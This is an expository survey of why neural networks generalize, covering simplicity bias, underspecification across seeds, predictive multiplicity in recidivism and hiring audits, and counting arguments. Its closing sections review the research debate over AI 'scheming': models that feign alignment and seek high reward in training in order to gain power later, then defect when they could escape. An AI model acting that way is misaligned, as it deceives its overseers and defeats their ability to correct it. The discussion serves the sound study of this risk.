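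Some theory now covers continuous weights. In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) study a ReLU network of width W and depth D whose weights are chosen uniformly at random from all those, within a fixed range, that fit n examples to a set precision. They prove that if a smaller network, of width w and depth d, closely approximates the true rule, the random fit will very probably miss that precision on a fraction of at most about wdWD/n of new inputs, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. If W is 1,000, D is 10, w is 5 and d is 2, then wdWD is 100,000, about a hundredth of the large network's roughly ten million weights.

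The proof shows that the large network can contain the small one in many ways. Each weight of the large network can also vary slightly without spoiling the result, so these good fits fill a substantial volume. The volume of bad fits shrinks quickly as n grows, for the same reason as in the guarantee for finite classes.

Madhow and Wang also allow some training labels to be wrong. When a fixed share ε of them is wrong, their limit on the error of a suitably deep network is roughly Wε, where W is the network's width. At a width of 1,000, this limit is useless unless fewer than one label in 1,000 is wrong. The result also depends on the assumption that a small network can explain the data.

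### Random networks favor simple functions

Almost all the functions that fit 600 labeled digits would get only about 10% of the other digits right, yet the typical network that fits those 600 gets 75%. This is possible because some functions correspond to far more weight settings than others, so choosing weights at random makes those functions more likely.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, measured how often networks with random weights compute different functions that take seven bits and return 0 or 1. There are 128 possible inputs, and so 2¹²⁸ such functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. They drew 100 million random weight settings for a network with ten layers of 40 tanh units and recorded which function each setting computed. To measure a function's complexity, they listed its 128 outputs in order and estimated how far a standard compression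 method could shorten the list. By this measure, a list of 128 zeros is very simple and a patternless list is complex.

The probability of a function fell roughly exponentially as its complexity rose. The researchers varied the strength of this bias toward simple functions by changing σ, the standard deviation of the random weights. When σ is large, a tanh network enters a "chaotic" regime and the bias weakens. Even with σ = 8, the researchers estimated that the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function.

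Even that preference was too weak to outweigh the much larger number of complex functions. The number of functions with complexity K grows in proportion to 2ᴷ, so there are 2⁸⁰, or about 10²⁴, times as many functions of complexity 100 as of complexity 20. If each function's probability is proportional to 2⁻ᴷ, the two effects cancel, and a random network is equally likely to have either complexity. This is close to what happened with σ = 1. If the probability falls more slowly, in proportion to 2^(−K/2), a random network is about 10¹² times as likely to have complexity 100 as complexity 20.

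Mingard and colleagues then trained the networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions (2⁶⁴) fit the 64 training examples. A learner that chose among them at random did no better than chance. When the target was simple, the network with σ = 1 made far fewer errors than the one with σ = 8. When the target was very complex, both networks did badly. The bias toward simple functions therefore helps only when the target is fairly simple.

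The researchers also predicted the complexity of the functions that training would find. For each level of complexity, they multiplied the probability that a random network has that complexity by the chance that the most accurate functions of that complexity would fit the training examples. The predictions closely matched the results of gradient descent for several targets and amounts of data. This suggests that, for these small problems, training mostly finds the kinds of function that random weights make likely.

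This finding is compatible with the large advantage that Peleg and Hein measured for gradient descent. Mingard and colleagues distinguish between why flexible networks predict well at all and how to improve a network that already predicts fairly well. They offer simplicity bias as an answer to the first question, and accept that gradient descent may add useful biases of its own. In Peleg and Hein's experiment, the first question concerns the difference between 50% and 82.8%, and the second concerns the difference between 82.8% and 96.3%.

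The evidence for images is less direct, because the networks were too large for the researchers to measure the probabilities of individual functions. Mingard and colleagues trained tanh networks on 1,000 MNIST images and 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, and found that accuracy fell as they increased σ or added layers. Random networks with a larger σ also computed more complex functions, judging by an estimate of how densely their decision boundaries were packed. When the researchers randomized a quarter or a half of the MNIST training labels, which makes the target more complex, the network with the stronger bias lost some of its advantage. With ReLU units, changing σ hardly affected the bias even in the seven-bit problem, so the bias's importance can't be tested this way in the most common kind of network.

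In the seven-bit problem, Mingard and colleagues trained the network with σ = 1, which has a strong bias toward simplicity, from 1,000 random starting points for each target. Despite this bias, the network reached many different functions that fitted the examples perfectly. The most common one was typically simpler than the target.

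## Equally accurate models that disagree: retraining experiments and audits

When engineers retrain a practical model on the same data, they usually get a different function with almost the same held-out accuracy. The statistician Leo Breiman described the wider problem in 2001 and named it the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which several people give credible but incompatible accounts of one crime. He was concerned that models can fit the data equally well but imply different explanations, making it unclear which explanation to prefer (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026, *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*). For example, there are 142,506 ways to choose five explanatory variables from 30, and several of the resulting regressions may predict almost equally well but attribute the outcome to different variables.

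Neural networks can also differ because their training involves random choices. A random seed, the number that starts a computer's random-number generator, determines the starting weights and the order of the examples. In 2019 Tom McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned the language model BERT, meaning they trained it further, to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They did this 100 times, changing only the seed. All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test sentences. But on pairs such as "The judge thanked the clerk" and "The clerk thanked the judge", which share every word but differ in meaning, their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%.

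### Underspecification

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models with equally good held-out performance. This is a problem when those models behave differently in use. A different, more familiar failure occurs when the training data contain a misleading clue that every accurate model has to use. For instance, doctors often draw ink marks around skin lesions they believe are cancerous, and a network trained on such photographs learns to look for ink. Retraining reproduces that failure. If the data allow accurate models both with and without the clue, retraining instead produces models that fail in different ways.

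Even an epidemic model with only two unknown numbers can fit early data equally well with different values that lead to different forecasts. The two numbers are the transmission rate, β, and the average number of days a person stays infectious, D. Early in an epidemic, while almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at a rate of β − 1/D, so early case counts determine this difference but not β or D separately. A disease with β = 0.3 and D = 10 grows at a rate of 0.2 a day, and so does one with β = 0.7 and D = 2. At the peak, however, about 30% of the population is infectious in the first case and 4.5% in the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model to simulated early data, the forecast depended on the value of D at which the fitting started.

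To look for underspecification in larger systems, they retrained each system several times with small changes, usually a new seed. They checked that the copies did almost equally well on held-out data, then ran stress tests, which use inputs designed to reveal a particular weakness. In one case they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger classifier already trained on about 300 million other images. The stress tests used distorted ImageNet photographs and ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives the copies' average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

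| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

Accuracy varied about 20 times as much between copies of ResNet-50 on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images did little to predict its accuracy on distorted ones. The copies had almost the same accuracy on ObjectNet, but two of them gave different answers for 51% of its images on average, compared with 16% of ordinary ImageNet photographs. Some of the extra disagreement on ObjectNet is due to its difficulty, since the models usually get its images wrong and there are many possible wrong answers.

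The second case was a network that predicts whether a hospital patient will develop acute kidney injury within 48 hours. D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 versions on the records of 703,782 patients, using three network designs and five seeds for each. The versions scored between 34.6 and 36.6 on a standard measure of how well a model finds injuries without raising false alarms.

Doctors diagnose this injury from the level of creatinine in the blood. Hospitals usually measure creatinine in the morning with a broad set of other tests, and order extra, narrower tests for patients who need closer attention. The time of a test is therefore a clue to the patient's risk, but one that depends on hospital routine and may not work elsewhere. The researchers shifted the recorded times, then also removed the blood tests that had no direct bearing on the diagnosis. Scores fell and varied more, especially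 after both changes. For two networks that differed only in their seed, most of the decisions that changed in one did not change in the other.

The recorded times do not seem necessary for accuracy. In a preliminary test, a version of the model trained without them did just as well on ordinary held-out records. However, kidney function itself varies over the day, so the times do not reflect only hospital routine.

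The evidence from the study's other cases varies in strength. Ten classifiers of eye images differed more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on ordinary test images, and sampling noise did not easily explain the difference. Ten classifiers of skin conditions varied beyond the expected noise on only one of the four skin types tested, a result the researchers describe as exploratory. The problem also occurs without neural networks. The researchers built 1,000 linear models that predict eye pressure from genetic variants, each using different representatives of groups of closely correlated variants. A model's performance on British test subjects was only weakly related to its performance on people from other backgrounds, with a rank correlation of 0.135.

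D'Amour and colleagues repeated McCoy's experiment with BERT, but also changed the seed for the model's original training. They trained BERT from scratch five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times. The seeds for original training and fine-tuning both affected the results on stress tests. The correlation between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on McCoy's test was only 0.07, so choosing the copy with the highest ordinary accuracy would not reliably find one that handles word order correctly.

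These experiments probably understate the variety of possible models, because they mostly changed only the random seed. Engineers also choose the learning rate, network design and data representation, often for convenience. D'Amour and colleagues recommend adding requirements that suit the application and testing for them directly. Averaging the models' answers is not a reliable substitute, because some may behave badly in the new setting.

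### Language models that diverge and reconverge

Language models give a probability for every possible next token, so they can disagree even when their most likely token is the same. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) measured this disagreement with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two models give identical probabilities and large when one model gives a very low probability to a token that has a high probability under the other. The models came from PolyPythias (van der Wal et al., 2025), a collection of training runs with ten different seeds for each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Fehlauer and colleagues compared five runs of each size at many points during training, using 4,662 tokens of English text.

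The comparison showed four phases. Until about step 16, all the models gave nearly equal probabilities to every token, so they differed little. Between steps 16 and 256, they became much more similar because they all learned how common each token is, without yet using the preceding text. From step 256 to about step 2,000, they moved sharply apart as they began to use that text. After that they slowly became more similar again, starting around the time they got better at using long passages of context.

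Each model's predictions of real text improved throughout training, even while the models' predictions were becoming less alike. This can happen because the models all start from the overall token frequencies, then approach the true probabilities in different ways. If they all reached the true probabilities, they would agree completely.

Larger models reconverged faster, while the smallest hardly reconverged and ended training about as different from one another as they had been at the start. Models converged well on common tokens and function words such as "the", but varied more between seeds on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, they ended up further apart than they had been before training.

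The researchers found a similar pattern when the models had to choose the grammatical sentence from a pair. Another family of models, trained to fill in missing words, also diverged and then slowly reconverged, although its saved versions did not cover the earliest training steps. The trend with size suggests that much larger models would agree more closely, but the largest model in the main experiment had only 410 million parameters, so the results do not establish how closely.

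### Different sources of randomness

The random seed can affect one property of a network far more than another. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small image classifiers on MNIST, stopping each when it reached 99.4% accuracy on the test set. They then used a verifier, a program that tries to prove that no small change to an image's pixels can alter the classifier's output. At one limit on the size of the change, the verifier succeeded for an average of 54 images out of 100, with a standard deviation between seeds of 28.9, while the standard deviation in accuracy was 0.057 percentage points.

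Choosing the most robust network does not always solve this problem. Le and Cao split the 100 images in half and compared the results. For MNIST, the networks that did well on one half also did well on the other, with a correlation above 0.96. For photographs of the surface of Mars, which the networks checked for frost, the correlation was as low as 0.31.

Le and Cao also surveyed 11 papers that reported improvements in certified robustness without giving confidence intervals. The largest improvement was 9.85 percentage points, which is less than the largest standard deviation between seeds in each of their own two experiments. But they used ordinary training, and networks trained specifically for robustness may vary less. The verifier also had only five minutes for each image, so part of the variation may come from differences in how easy the networks are to check.

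Apicella and colleagues separated three sources of randomness: the starting weights, the order of the examples and dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training. On each of three tabular and two image data sets, they trained 100 networks for each source while holding the other two fixed. They counted the networks whose accuracy was within a chosen tolerance of the best, then measured ambiguity, the share of test examples on which at least two of those networks disagreed.

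On the tabular data, varying the starting weights generally produced fewer networks within the tolerance than varying the order or the dropout, but those networks disagreed more often. The number of good models is therefore a poor guide to how much they disagree. Ambiguity reached about 50% on CIFAR-10, where average accuracy was about 86%, but was usually below 20% on Fashion-MNIST. The source of the randomness made less difference on both image data sets than on the tabular data. The experiment did not separate the effect of the images from that of the network architecture, which also differed.

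The networks could also reach the same answer from different evidence. For pairs that agreed on an example, the researchers compared the input features that each of four explanation methods marked as most important for each network. On the tabular data, the overlap was generally lowest for pairs with different starting weights. These methods estimate which features influenced an answer and do not reveal a network's full mechanism, but the result suggests that counting conflicting predictions misses some differences between models.

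### Counting the people affected

Models that make decisions about people can be equally accurate overall yet give the same person different answers. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity. A model's overall accuracy does not show who would have received a different answer from an equally accurate model. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) measure predictive multiplicity for each person with a conflict ratio, the share of models that give the less common answer. The ratio ranges from 0, when all the models agree, to 0.5, when they are evenly divided.

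Suppose five models each assess ten loan applicants. All five are right about the first seven. The other three applicants would repay their loans, but some of the models reject them:

| Applicant | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D | Model E | Conflict ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | reject | approve | approve | approve | approve | 0.2 |
| 9 | approve | reject | reject | approve | approve | 0.4 |
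| 10 | approve | approve | approve | reject | reject | 0.4 |

Each model makes one mistake, so all five are 90% accurate. Ambiguity is 30%, because three of the ten applicants receive conflicting predictions. If we count only applicants with a conflict ratio above 0.3, it is 20%. Pairwise agreement is the probability that two different models, chosen at random, agree about a randomly chosen applicant. Of the ten pairs of models, four disagree about applicant 8, six about applicant 9 and six about applicant 10. That makes 16 disagreements in 100 comparisons, so pairwise agreement is 84%.

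These measures can differ widely for the same models. Adding a model also never lowers ambiguity, because one model that disagrees is enough to create a conflict. If a sixth model with 90% accuracy wrongly rejected applicant 1, ambiguity would rise to 40%, even though the other five still agreed about that applicant.

How much equally accurate models disagree depends on how much their mistakes overlap. If all five models made their one mistake on the same applicant, they would agree about everyone. If each made it on a different applicant, ambiguity would be 50% and pairwise agreement 80%. A formula in Singh and Castillo (2026), *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, shows that 80% is the lowest possible agreement for five models with this accuracy.

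### Audits of recidivism and employment predictions

Singh and Castillo studied RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to assess prisoners' risk of reoffending. They built a data set of about 17,500 releases between 2010 and 2019, with 43 features for each person. They searched for scoring systems, which add up whole-number points for a person's features and predict reoffending if the total reaches a cutoff. Each system had to lower a person's score for progress in rehabilitation and have similar error rates for groups defined by age, sex and nationality.

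The search found 78 scoring systems with nearly the same performance on the training data. For 1,881 people released in 2019, two systems picked at random made the same prediction 91% of the time. Across all 78 systems, about 30% of the people received conflicting predictions. Most of the conflicts involved people with scores close to the cutoff.

This is much less disagreement than the error rate alone would allow. The search started from scoring systems that were wrong about 35% of the time, and pairs of models in a large set with that error rate could agree as little as 54% of the time on average. The actual agreement was higher because the models tended to be wrong about the same people. Singh and Castillo suggest that the extra requirements may also have reduced disagreement by excluding many other accurate models. Their search was incomplete, so a wider one might find conflicts for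 more people.

Singh and Castillo proposed using the lowest of the models' risk scores when the models disagreed. This reduced the share of non-reoffenders wrongly predicted to reoffend from 43% with the initial scoring systems to 28%, but raised the share of reoffenders missed from 17% to 31%. The average accuracy across the two groups hardly changed. Singh and Castillo defend the policy on the legal principle that doubt should favor the defendant. This is a judgment about who should bear the harm from mistakes, and the data cannot settle it.

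Frohnapfel and colleagues looked for conflicts by retraining decision trees, which predict an outcome through a series of questions about a person's features. One task was to predict whether people in California had jobs, using 13 features from census survey data. The best tree was 77.6% accurate, and they kept trees with accuracy within ten percentage points of that. They found fewer conflicts when every tree learned from the same 7,000 people than when the training data also varied. Drawing a new sample from those 7,000 people for each tree, with some people repeated and others left out, revealed many of the conflicts they had missed. Audits that retrain on the same data and change only the random seed can therefore underestimate how many people a different model would affect.

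Retraining can still identify most of the people whose predictions vary between models, even if it finds only a small share of those models. For records from COMPAS, an American tool that predicts reoffending, an exhaustive search found more than two million sufficiently good trees. For 52% of the people in the test data, at least two of these trees disagreed. With only 500 retrained trees, the figure was 48%. Both figures are well above the 30% in Catalonia, but the data, models and tolerances differed, so the comparison does not show that COMPAS is inherently more arbitrary.

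The European Union's AI Act covers uses such as hiring and access to essential services, and requires appropriate accuracy from systems it classes as high-risk. Providers of these systems must also document accuracy for the "specific persons or groups of persons" on whom they intend the system to be used. Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that conflict ratios could help meet this requirement, and that a human should examine cases with high ratios. But the Act does not mention conflict ratios, and because the phrase includes groups, a provider could argue that accuracy figures for groups are enough. A low conflict ratio also does not guarantee a correct decision, because all the models may make the same mistake.

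### Whether more data reduces disagreement

More data can remove disagreement caused by small training samples. Suppose 60% of a group of similar borrowers repay their loans, and each of many models predicts the more common outcome in its own random sample of these borrowers. If each sample contains 25 borrowers, about 15% of the models will predict default while the rest predict repayment. With 401 borrowers in each sample, fewer than one model in 10,000 will predict default.

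Noise in the outcomes slows this process. If only 51% of the borrowers repay, each sample needs about 2,500 borrowers, instead of 25, to reduce the share of dissenting models to roughly 15%. If exactly half repay, the models remain evenly divided however large the samples are, because either prediction is right half the time. A new feature that helps distinguish borrowers who repay from those who don't could still break the tie.

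Frohnapfel and colleagues created a similar situation with artificial data. Half of the points came from a region where both labels were equally common, so the ideal conflict ratio there was 0.5. Decision trees trained on separate samples of 8,000 points reached this ratio, while trees trained on one shared sample tended to agree. They agreed because of chance variation in that sample, not because of a real pattern in the region.

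If models disagree about inputs that their data source never produces, more examples from that source do not help resolve the disagreement. The yellow pixel in Aaronson's photographs illustrates this, and the camera type missing from the eye images is a practical example.

Few experiments directly test the effect of sample size. Apicella and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Poiret and colleagues, who found that explanations from equally good models became more consistent as the training data grew. The language models of Fehlauer and colleagues diverged and then reconverged as they processed more text, but the number of training steps also increased, so the effect of the data alone is unclear.

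In the ImageNet experiment, two copies of BiT disagreed on about 6.4% of ordinary images, compared with 16% for ResNet-50. BiT learned from far more images, but it was also a larger network, and all its copies started from the same pretrained weights. Any of these differences could have reduced the disagreement. Even with so much training data, two copies of BiT still disagreed on about 25% of the unusual photographs in ObjectNet.

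### Noise and the choice of tolerance

Lesia Semenova, Cynthia Rudin and colleagues found that noisier datasets tend to have larger Rashomon sets. One reason is that random errors in the labels make good and bad models harder to tell apart. Suppose model A is right about 90% of cases and model B about 80%. If we reverse 30% of the labels at random, A matches 66% of the new labels and B matches 62%, so the gap between them shrinks from ten percentage points to four. If A is the best model and the Rashomon set contains every model within five points of it, the noise brings B into the set.

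The opposite can happen if we require a fixed level of accuracy. With a cutoff of 65%, both models qualify on the original labels, but only A qualifies on the noisy ones. *Data as a Lever* (Ganesh, Hsu and Farnadi, 2026) uses such a cutoff to compare neighboring data sets, which are the same size and differ in only a few examples. Developers choose between such data sets when they decide which people to label next or how to fill in missing values.

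They prove a result for two data sets that differ in one example. Suppose every good model does at least as badly on that example in the first data set as on its replacement in the second. Any model that meets the cutoff on the first data set then also meets it on the second, so the first, harder data set cannot have the larger Rashomon set. It cannot have higher ambiguity either, because removing models from a Rashomon set never creates a conflict. Under some further assumptions, the two classes also overlap more in the harder data set.

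The link between overlap and disagreement is a conjecture for data sets that differ in many examples. Ganesh and colleagues tested it by starting with 500, 1,000 or 2,000 labeled people and adding 100 more at each of five steps, using different methods to choose whom to add. They then compared the resulting data sets of the same size. Greater overlap between the classes usually went with lower ambiguity. The average rank correlation between the two ranged from −0.44 to −0.84 for logistic regression, but only from −0.01 to −0.41 for random forests, which combine many decision trees. In an income-prediction task, changing how missing values were filled in could raise ambiguity from 14% to 24%.

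These results do not contradict those of Semenova and colleagues, because the two groups use different rules for deciding which models are good. One rule accepts any model whose performance is within a set tolerance of the best model's, even if all the models are poor. The other accepts only models that meet a fixed cutoff for a particular job, and on very noisy data there may be none. A claim that noise or extra data increases disagreement is therefore incomplete unless it states which rule was used.

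If the tolerance does not shrink as data are added, some disagreement remains, as with the mango thresholds. In the example where 60% of a group of borrowers repay, predicting default for the whole group lowers accuracy by 20 percentage points within the group, but by only 0.4 points overall if the group makes up 2% of all borrowers. A model that does this stays in a Rashomon set with a tolerance of half a point, although retraining on large samples would almost never produce it. An audit that searches for every acceptable model can therefore find conflicts that an audit based on ordinary retraining would miss.

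### Simple models among many good ones

Rudin and colleagues argue that having many good models is useful because developers can choose one that is also simple, fair or easy to check. In 2022, Semenova, Rudin and Ronald Parr supported part of this argument by showing conditions under which a large Rashomon set is likely to contain a simple model. For example, suppose 5% of the models in a complex class are good. If 100 simple models were a random sample from that class, there would be a 99.4% chance that at least one of them was good. Real simple models are not a random sample, so the argument depends on how well they represent the larger class.

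On this view, if noisy outcomes make many models almost equally accurate, a simple model may do nearly as well as a complex one. The Catalan data fit this pattern. Singh and Castillo compared their initial scoring systems with CatBoost, a more complex method that combines many decision trees. The average accuracy across reoffenders and non-reoffenders was 70.0% for the scoring systems and 70.7% for CatBoost. Prison staff can check the points in a scoring system by hand, so a developer would need a strong reason to prefer the complex model here.

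A task with less noise may leave fewer good models to choose from, and simple models may be much less accurate on it than complex ones. When developers choose among good models for an extra property that varies by chance, such as robustness, they need fresh data to check that the advantage is real. Le and Cao found with the photographs of Mars that a network that looks unusually robust on one test set may not be so on another.

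Simplicity does not make the explanation unique either. The 78 scoring systems from Catalonia were all simple, and any two of them usually made the same prediction, but they assigned very different points to the same features. Two of these systems could therefore make the same prediction about a prisoner for different reasons.

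## Does counting the candidates tell us which one will be learned?

Most of the functions that fit a finite data set predict badly elsewhere, yet training usually returns one that predicts fairly well. The number of candidates of some kind therefore tells us little about the chance of learning one of them, unless we add a premise about how training chooses. The full argument from counts to probabilities is:

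1. Many candidates fit the training data.
2. Most of those candidates have property X.
3. Training is equally likely to return each candidate.
4. Therefore, training will probably return a candidate with property X.

Premise 3 does most of the work, and people often leave it unstated. Suppose there are 1,000 candidates and 990 of them have property X. If all are equally likely, the probability of X is 99%. If each of the other ten is 1,000 times as likely as each of the 990, it is only about 9%. In general,

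odds of X = (number with X ÷ number without X) × (average probability of one with X ÷ average probability of one without X)

Counting gives only the first ratio. In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares this kind of argument to a creationist one. Creationists count the possible amino acid sequences for a protein, point out that hardly any of them work, and conclude that chance could not have found one that does. A protein of 100 amino acids has about 10¹³⁰ possible sequences, but natural selection builds on sequences that already work rather than drawing from all of them at random.

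### Functions, weight settings and programs

Even if we accept equal probabilities, we have to decide what to count. Suppose two switches, A and B, control a lamp. The lamp was off with both switches down, with only A up, and with only B up. Nobody has tried both up. Two functions fit these observations: "never on" and "on only when both switches are up". If they are equally likely, the lamp has a 50% chance of coming on when both are up.

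Now suppose the learner is a single unit that turns the lamp on when w₁A + w₂B + b is positive. A switch counts as 1 when up and 0 when down, and w₁, w₂ and b can each be −1, 0 or 1. Of the 27 possible settings, 13 fit the observations. Only one of these, with w₁ = w₂ = 1 and b = −1, turns the lamp on when both switches are up, so the chance is now about 8%.

A third learner writes short programs, which are formulas made from the symbols A, B, AND, OR and NOT. Brackets don't count toward a formula's length. The only formulas of up to three symbols that fit are "A AND B" and "B AND A", and both turn the lamp on. A limit of four symbols allows four more, such as "A AND NOT A", none of which ever turns it on. Adding a symbol OFF, for a lamp that is always off, changes the answer again.

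| What we count | Number that fit | Share that turn the lamp on |
|---|---|---|
| Functions | 2 | 50% |
| Weight settings | 13 | 8% |
| Formulas of up to three symbols | 2 | 100% |
| Formulas of up to four symbols | 6 | 33% |
| Formulas of up to three symbols, with OFF | 10 | 20% |

Under the principle of indifference, we should treat possibilities as equally likely when we have no reason to favor any of them. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) illustrates the principle's weakness with Bertrand's paradox. The problem is to find the probability that a random chord of a circle (a straight line joining two points on it) is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The probability is 1/3 if we pick the two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if we pick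 the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. The problem has no single answer unless we specify how to draw the chord.

Counting a neural network's weight settings is a better guide to what it will learn than counting functions, because random weights produce simple functions far more often than complex ones. But gradient descent does not pick weights at random, and in Peleg and Hein's experiments it found much better fits than random sampling did.

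### Carlsmith's argument about scheming

People have debated the inference from counts most openly in discussions of AI scheming. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) defines a "schemer" as an AI that seeks high reward in training because it expects this to help it, or other AIs, gain power later. A schemer must understand that it is in training and care about what happens after the episode, the period whose results training rewards. A "training saint" simply pursues the goal that training specifies.

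An AI that wants to fill the world with paperclips could do whatever training rewards while it waits for a chance to pursue that goal. So could one that wants staples, or almost anything else. A non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal to earn the same reward. On the strict version of the counting argument, there are in this sense more schemers than non-schemers, so, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer. Carlsmith favors a hazier version, on which a model could apparently be a schemer in many ways and still get high reward, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless we have a reason to think training would avoid it. He admits that this version is "not especially principled", but thinks much of the case for expecting schemers rests on some version of the counting argument.

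The count may also be wrong. Carlsmith credits Katja Grace with pointing out that if paperclip and staple schemers earn the same reward, nothing in training keeps a schemer's goal from changing. A paperclip schemer that expects training to change its goal has less reason to cooperate, since it would later use its power to make staples instead. If it didn't cooperate, it would not get high reward and would no longer be a candidate. Carlsmith does not fully resolve this puzzle, and notes that an AI might tolerate small changes to its goal. He adds that schemers may earn slightly less reward than other models because they spend effort thinking about training and looking for opportunities to defect.

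### The comparison with overfitting

Belrose and Pope (2024) replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning would lead us to expect networks to overfit. There are far more ways to overfit than to generalize, because a network that overfits can do almost anything on unseen inputs, while one that generalizes has to compute a fairly specific function.

One example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 training problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so about 10^(430,096,561) functions fit the training problems. If we picked one at random, the chance that it would solve more than half of the remaining problems would be roughly 1 in 10^(185,000,000). But trained networks do generalize on this task. Wider networks also usually do better in practice, even though they can compute more functions and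 so, judging by the count, should do worse.

Belrose and Pope argue that networks can compute functions that fit the training data but fail on new data. They cite an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to do badly on held-out data. These networks fitted the training data almost perfectly and did no better than chance on a test set, yet their weights were usually close to those that ordinary training finds.

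Belrose and Pope conclude that the principle of indifference is unsound. It works for dice because people design them to be fair, and even a die's orientations are not all equally likely, since it hardly ever balances on a corner. Michael Huemer has suggested applying the principle only to the most fundamental variables in an explanation. A defender of Carlsmith's argument could then say that goals explain behavior, so we may count goals even if we may not count behaviors. Belrose and Pope reply that this assumes a network has a separate slot for its goal, which training is unlikely to produce because machinery that can serve any goal takes a lot of resources. In their view, a goal is a way of describing a pattern of behavior.

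Belrose and Pope illustrate this with the philosopher Jerry Fodor's question of whether a frog aims at flies or at small black dots. Both descriptions fit where nearly all small black dots are flies, and Belrose and Pope deny that there has to be a precise fact about which is correct. Carlsmith objects that people sometimes act on explicit goals, as when someone buys a plane ticket because they want to go to New York. If future AIs plan in this way, their goals will be more than convenient descriptions.

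Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming will arise spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Even if the counting argument fails, that does not by itself support such a low figure, because a bad argument for a conclusion is not evidence that the conclusion is false.

### Whether expecting overfitting was a mistake

Carlsmith replied that giving overfitting substantial weight may have been reasonable before anyone had the evidence. He compared the problem to guessing where Bob ate on Saturday, in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we know nothing about Bob's tastes, a Chinese restaurant is a sensible guess. Suppose we then learn that he recently went golfing, and that the city has 1,000 movie theaters and only 100 golf courses. Counting would have misled us about his leisure, but that mistake tells us little about what he likes to eat.

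The comparison understates the evidence from neural networks. Bob's golf outing is a single event, whereas networks have generalized on a huge range of tasks, and the same training process shapes both a network's predictions and any goals it has. A closer comparison would be a man who chose something other than the most common option week after week. We still would not know whether he liked Chinese food, but we would rely less on the number of restaurants. In the addition example, a bias toward good functions had to outweigh a ratio of about 10^(185,000,000) bad functions to each good one. If training can have a bias that strong, the number of schemers alone is weak evidence about how likely they are.

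Carlsmith makes a stronger argument when he says that good generalization is not evidence against schemers in particular. A schemer can also do well on ordinary tests, so evidence against schemers would have to come from some other property that training favors and schemers lack. Belrose and Pope suggest some candidates. For example, networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the input changes little, while a schemer has to change its behavior sharply when it notices a subtle sign that it could escape. This might make scheming harder to learn but does not rule it out, because networks also learn tasks in which a small change to the input matters a great deal. For instance, adding "not" to a sentence can reverse the correct answer to a question about it.

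### Counting algorithms instead

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher at Anthropic, agreed with Belrose and Pope that counting functions is unsound, but objected that they should have counted algorithms, as his own arguments do. An algorithm here is a particular way of computing a function. Many algorithms can compute the same function, and a simple function has more of them because its program leaves more room for parts that do nothing.

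Suppose a learner tries to fit some points on a straight line by choosing 1,000 bits at random and running them as a program. If the first 20 bits are enough to specify the line and the program ignores the rest, 2⁹⁸⁰ programs produce the line. If memorizing the points takes 500 bits and the other 500 determine the values elsewhere, 2⁵⁰⁰ programs memorize the points. The learner is then 2⁴⁸⁰ times as likely to find the line as to memorize the points, although the line is one function and memorizing can produce up to 2⁵⁰⁰ different functions. Counting programs correctly favors generalization here, so the comparison with overfitting does not refute this way of counting.

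Hubinger's method is a valid way to reason, but its answer about scheming depends on how the candidate algorithms are weighted. Belrose objected that programs of varying length have little to do with a network of fixed size and structure. Hubinger replied that program length was only an illustration, that other ways of weighting algorithms would also work, and that he had no airtight argument that deception is likely.

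The AI researcher Alex Turner had written two papers that used counting arguments to study why AIs might seek power. In a 2024 memo, he largely sided with Belrose and Pope. He wrote that a repaired argument would have to estimate how much of the space of weight settings leads to scheming, allowing for the many settings that compute the same function. This is much harder than counting functions, and none of the participants offered an estimate. The volume experiments with small image classifiers could sort networks by test accuracy, but a schemer may have the same test accuracy as a non-schemer.

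Turner did not claim to have ruled out scheming, and he excluded AIs that people purposely train to act as autonomous agents. That exclusion is important because Carlsmith thinks goals that extend beyond the episode are more likely in models trained to achieve long-term results, such as making money for a company over the next year.

Later comments on Belrose and Pope's essay debated whether counting still matters once we weight candidates by simplicity. One reader described a coin that lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips. Almost every guess about its bias is wrong, but we can still be confident that the bias is close to 0.6, because some guesses are far more probable than others. Another replied that counting and weighting by simplicity are equivalent, because a long list of possible goals corresponds to a short instruction, "pick any goal", so a simplicity-weighted count can still favor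 schemers.

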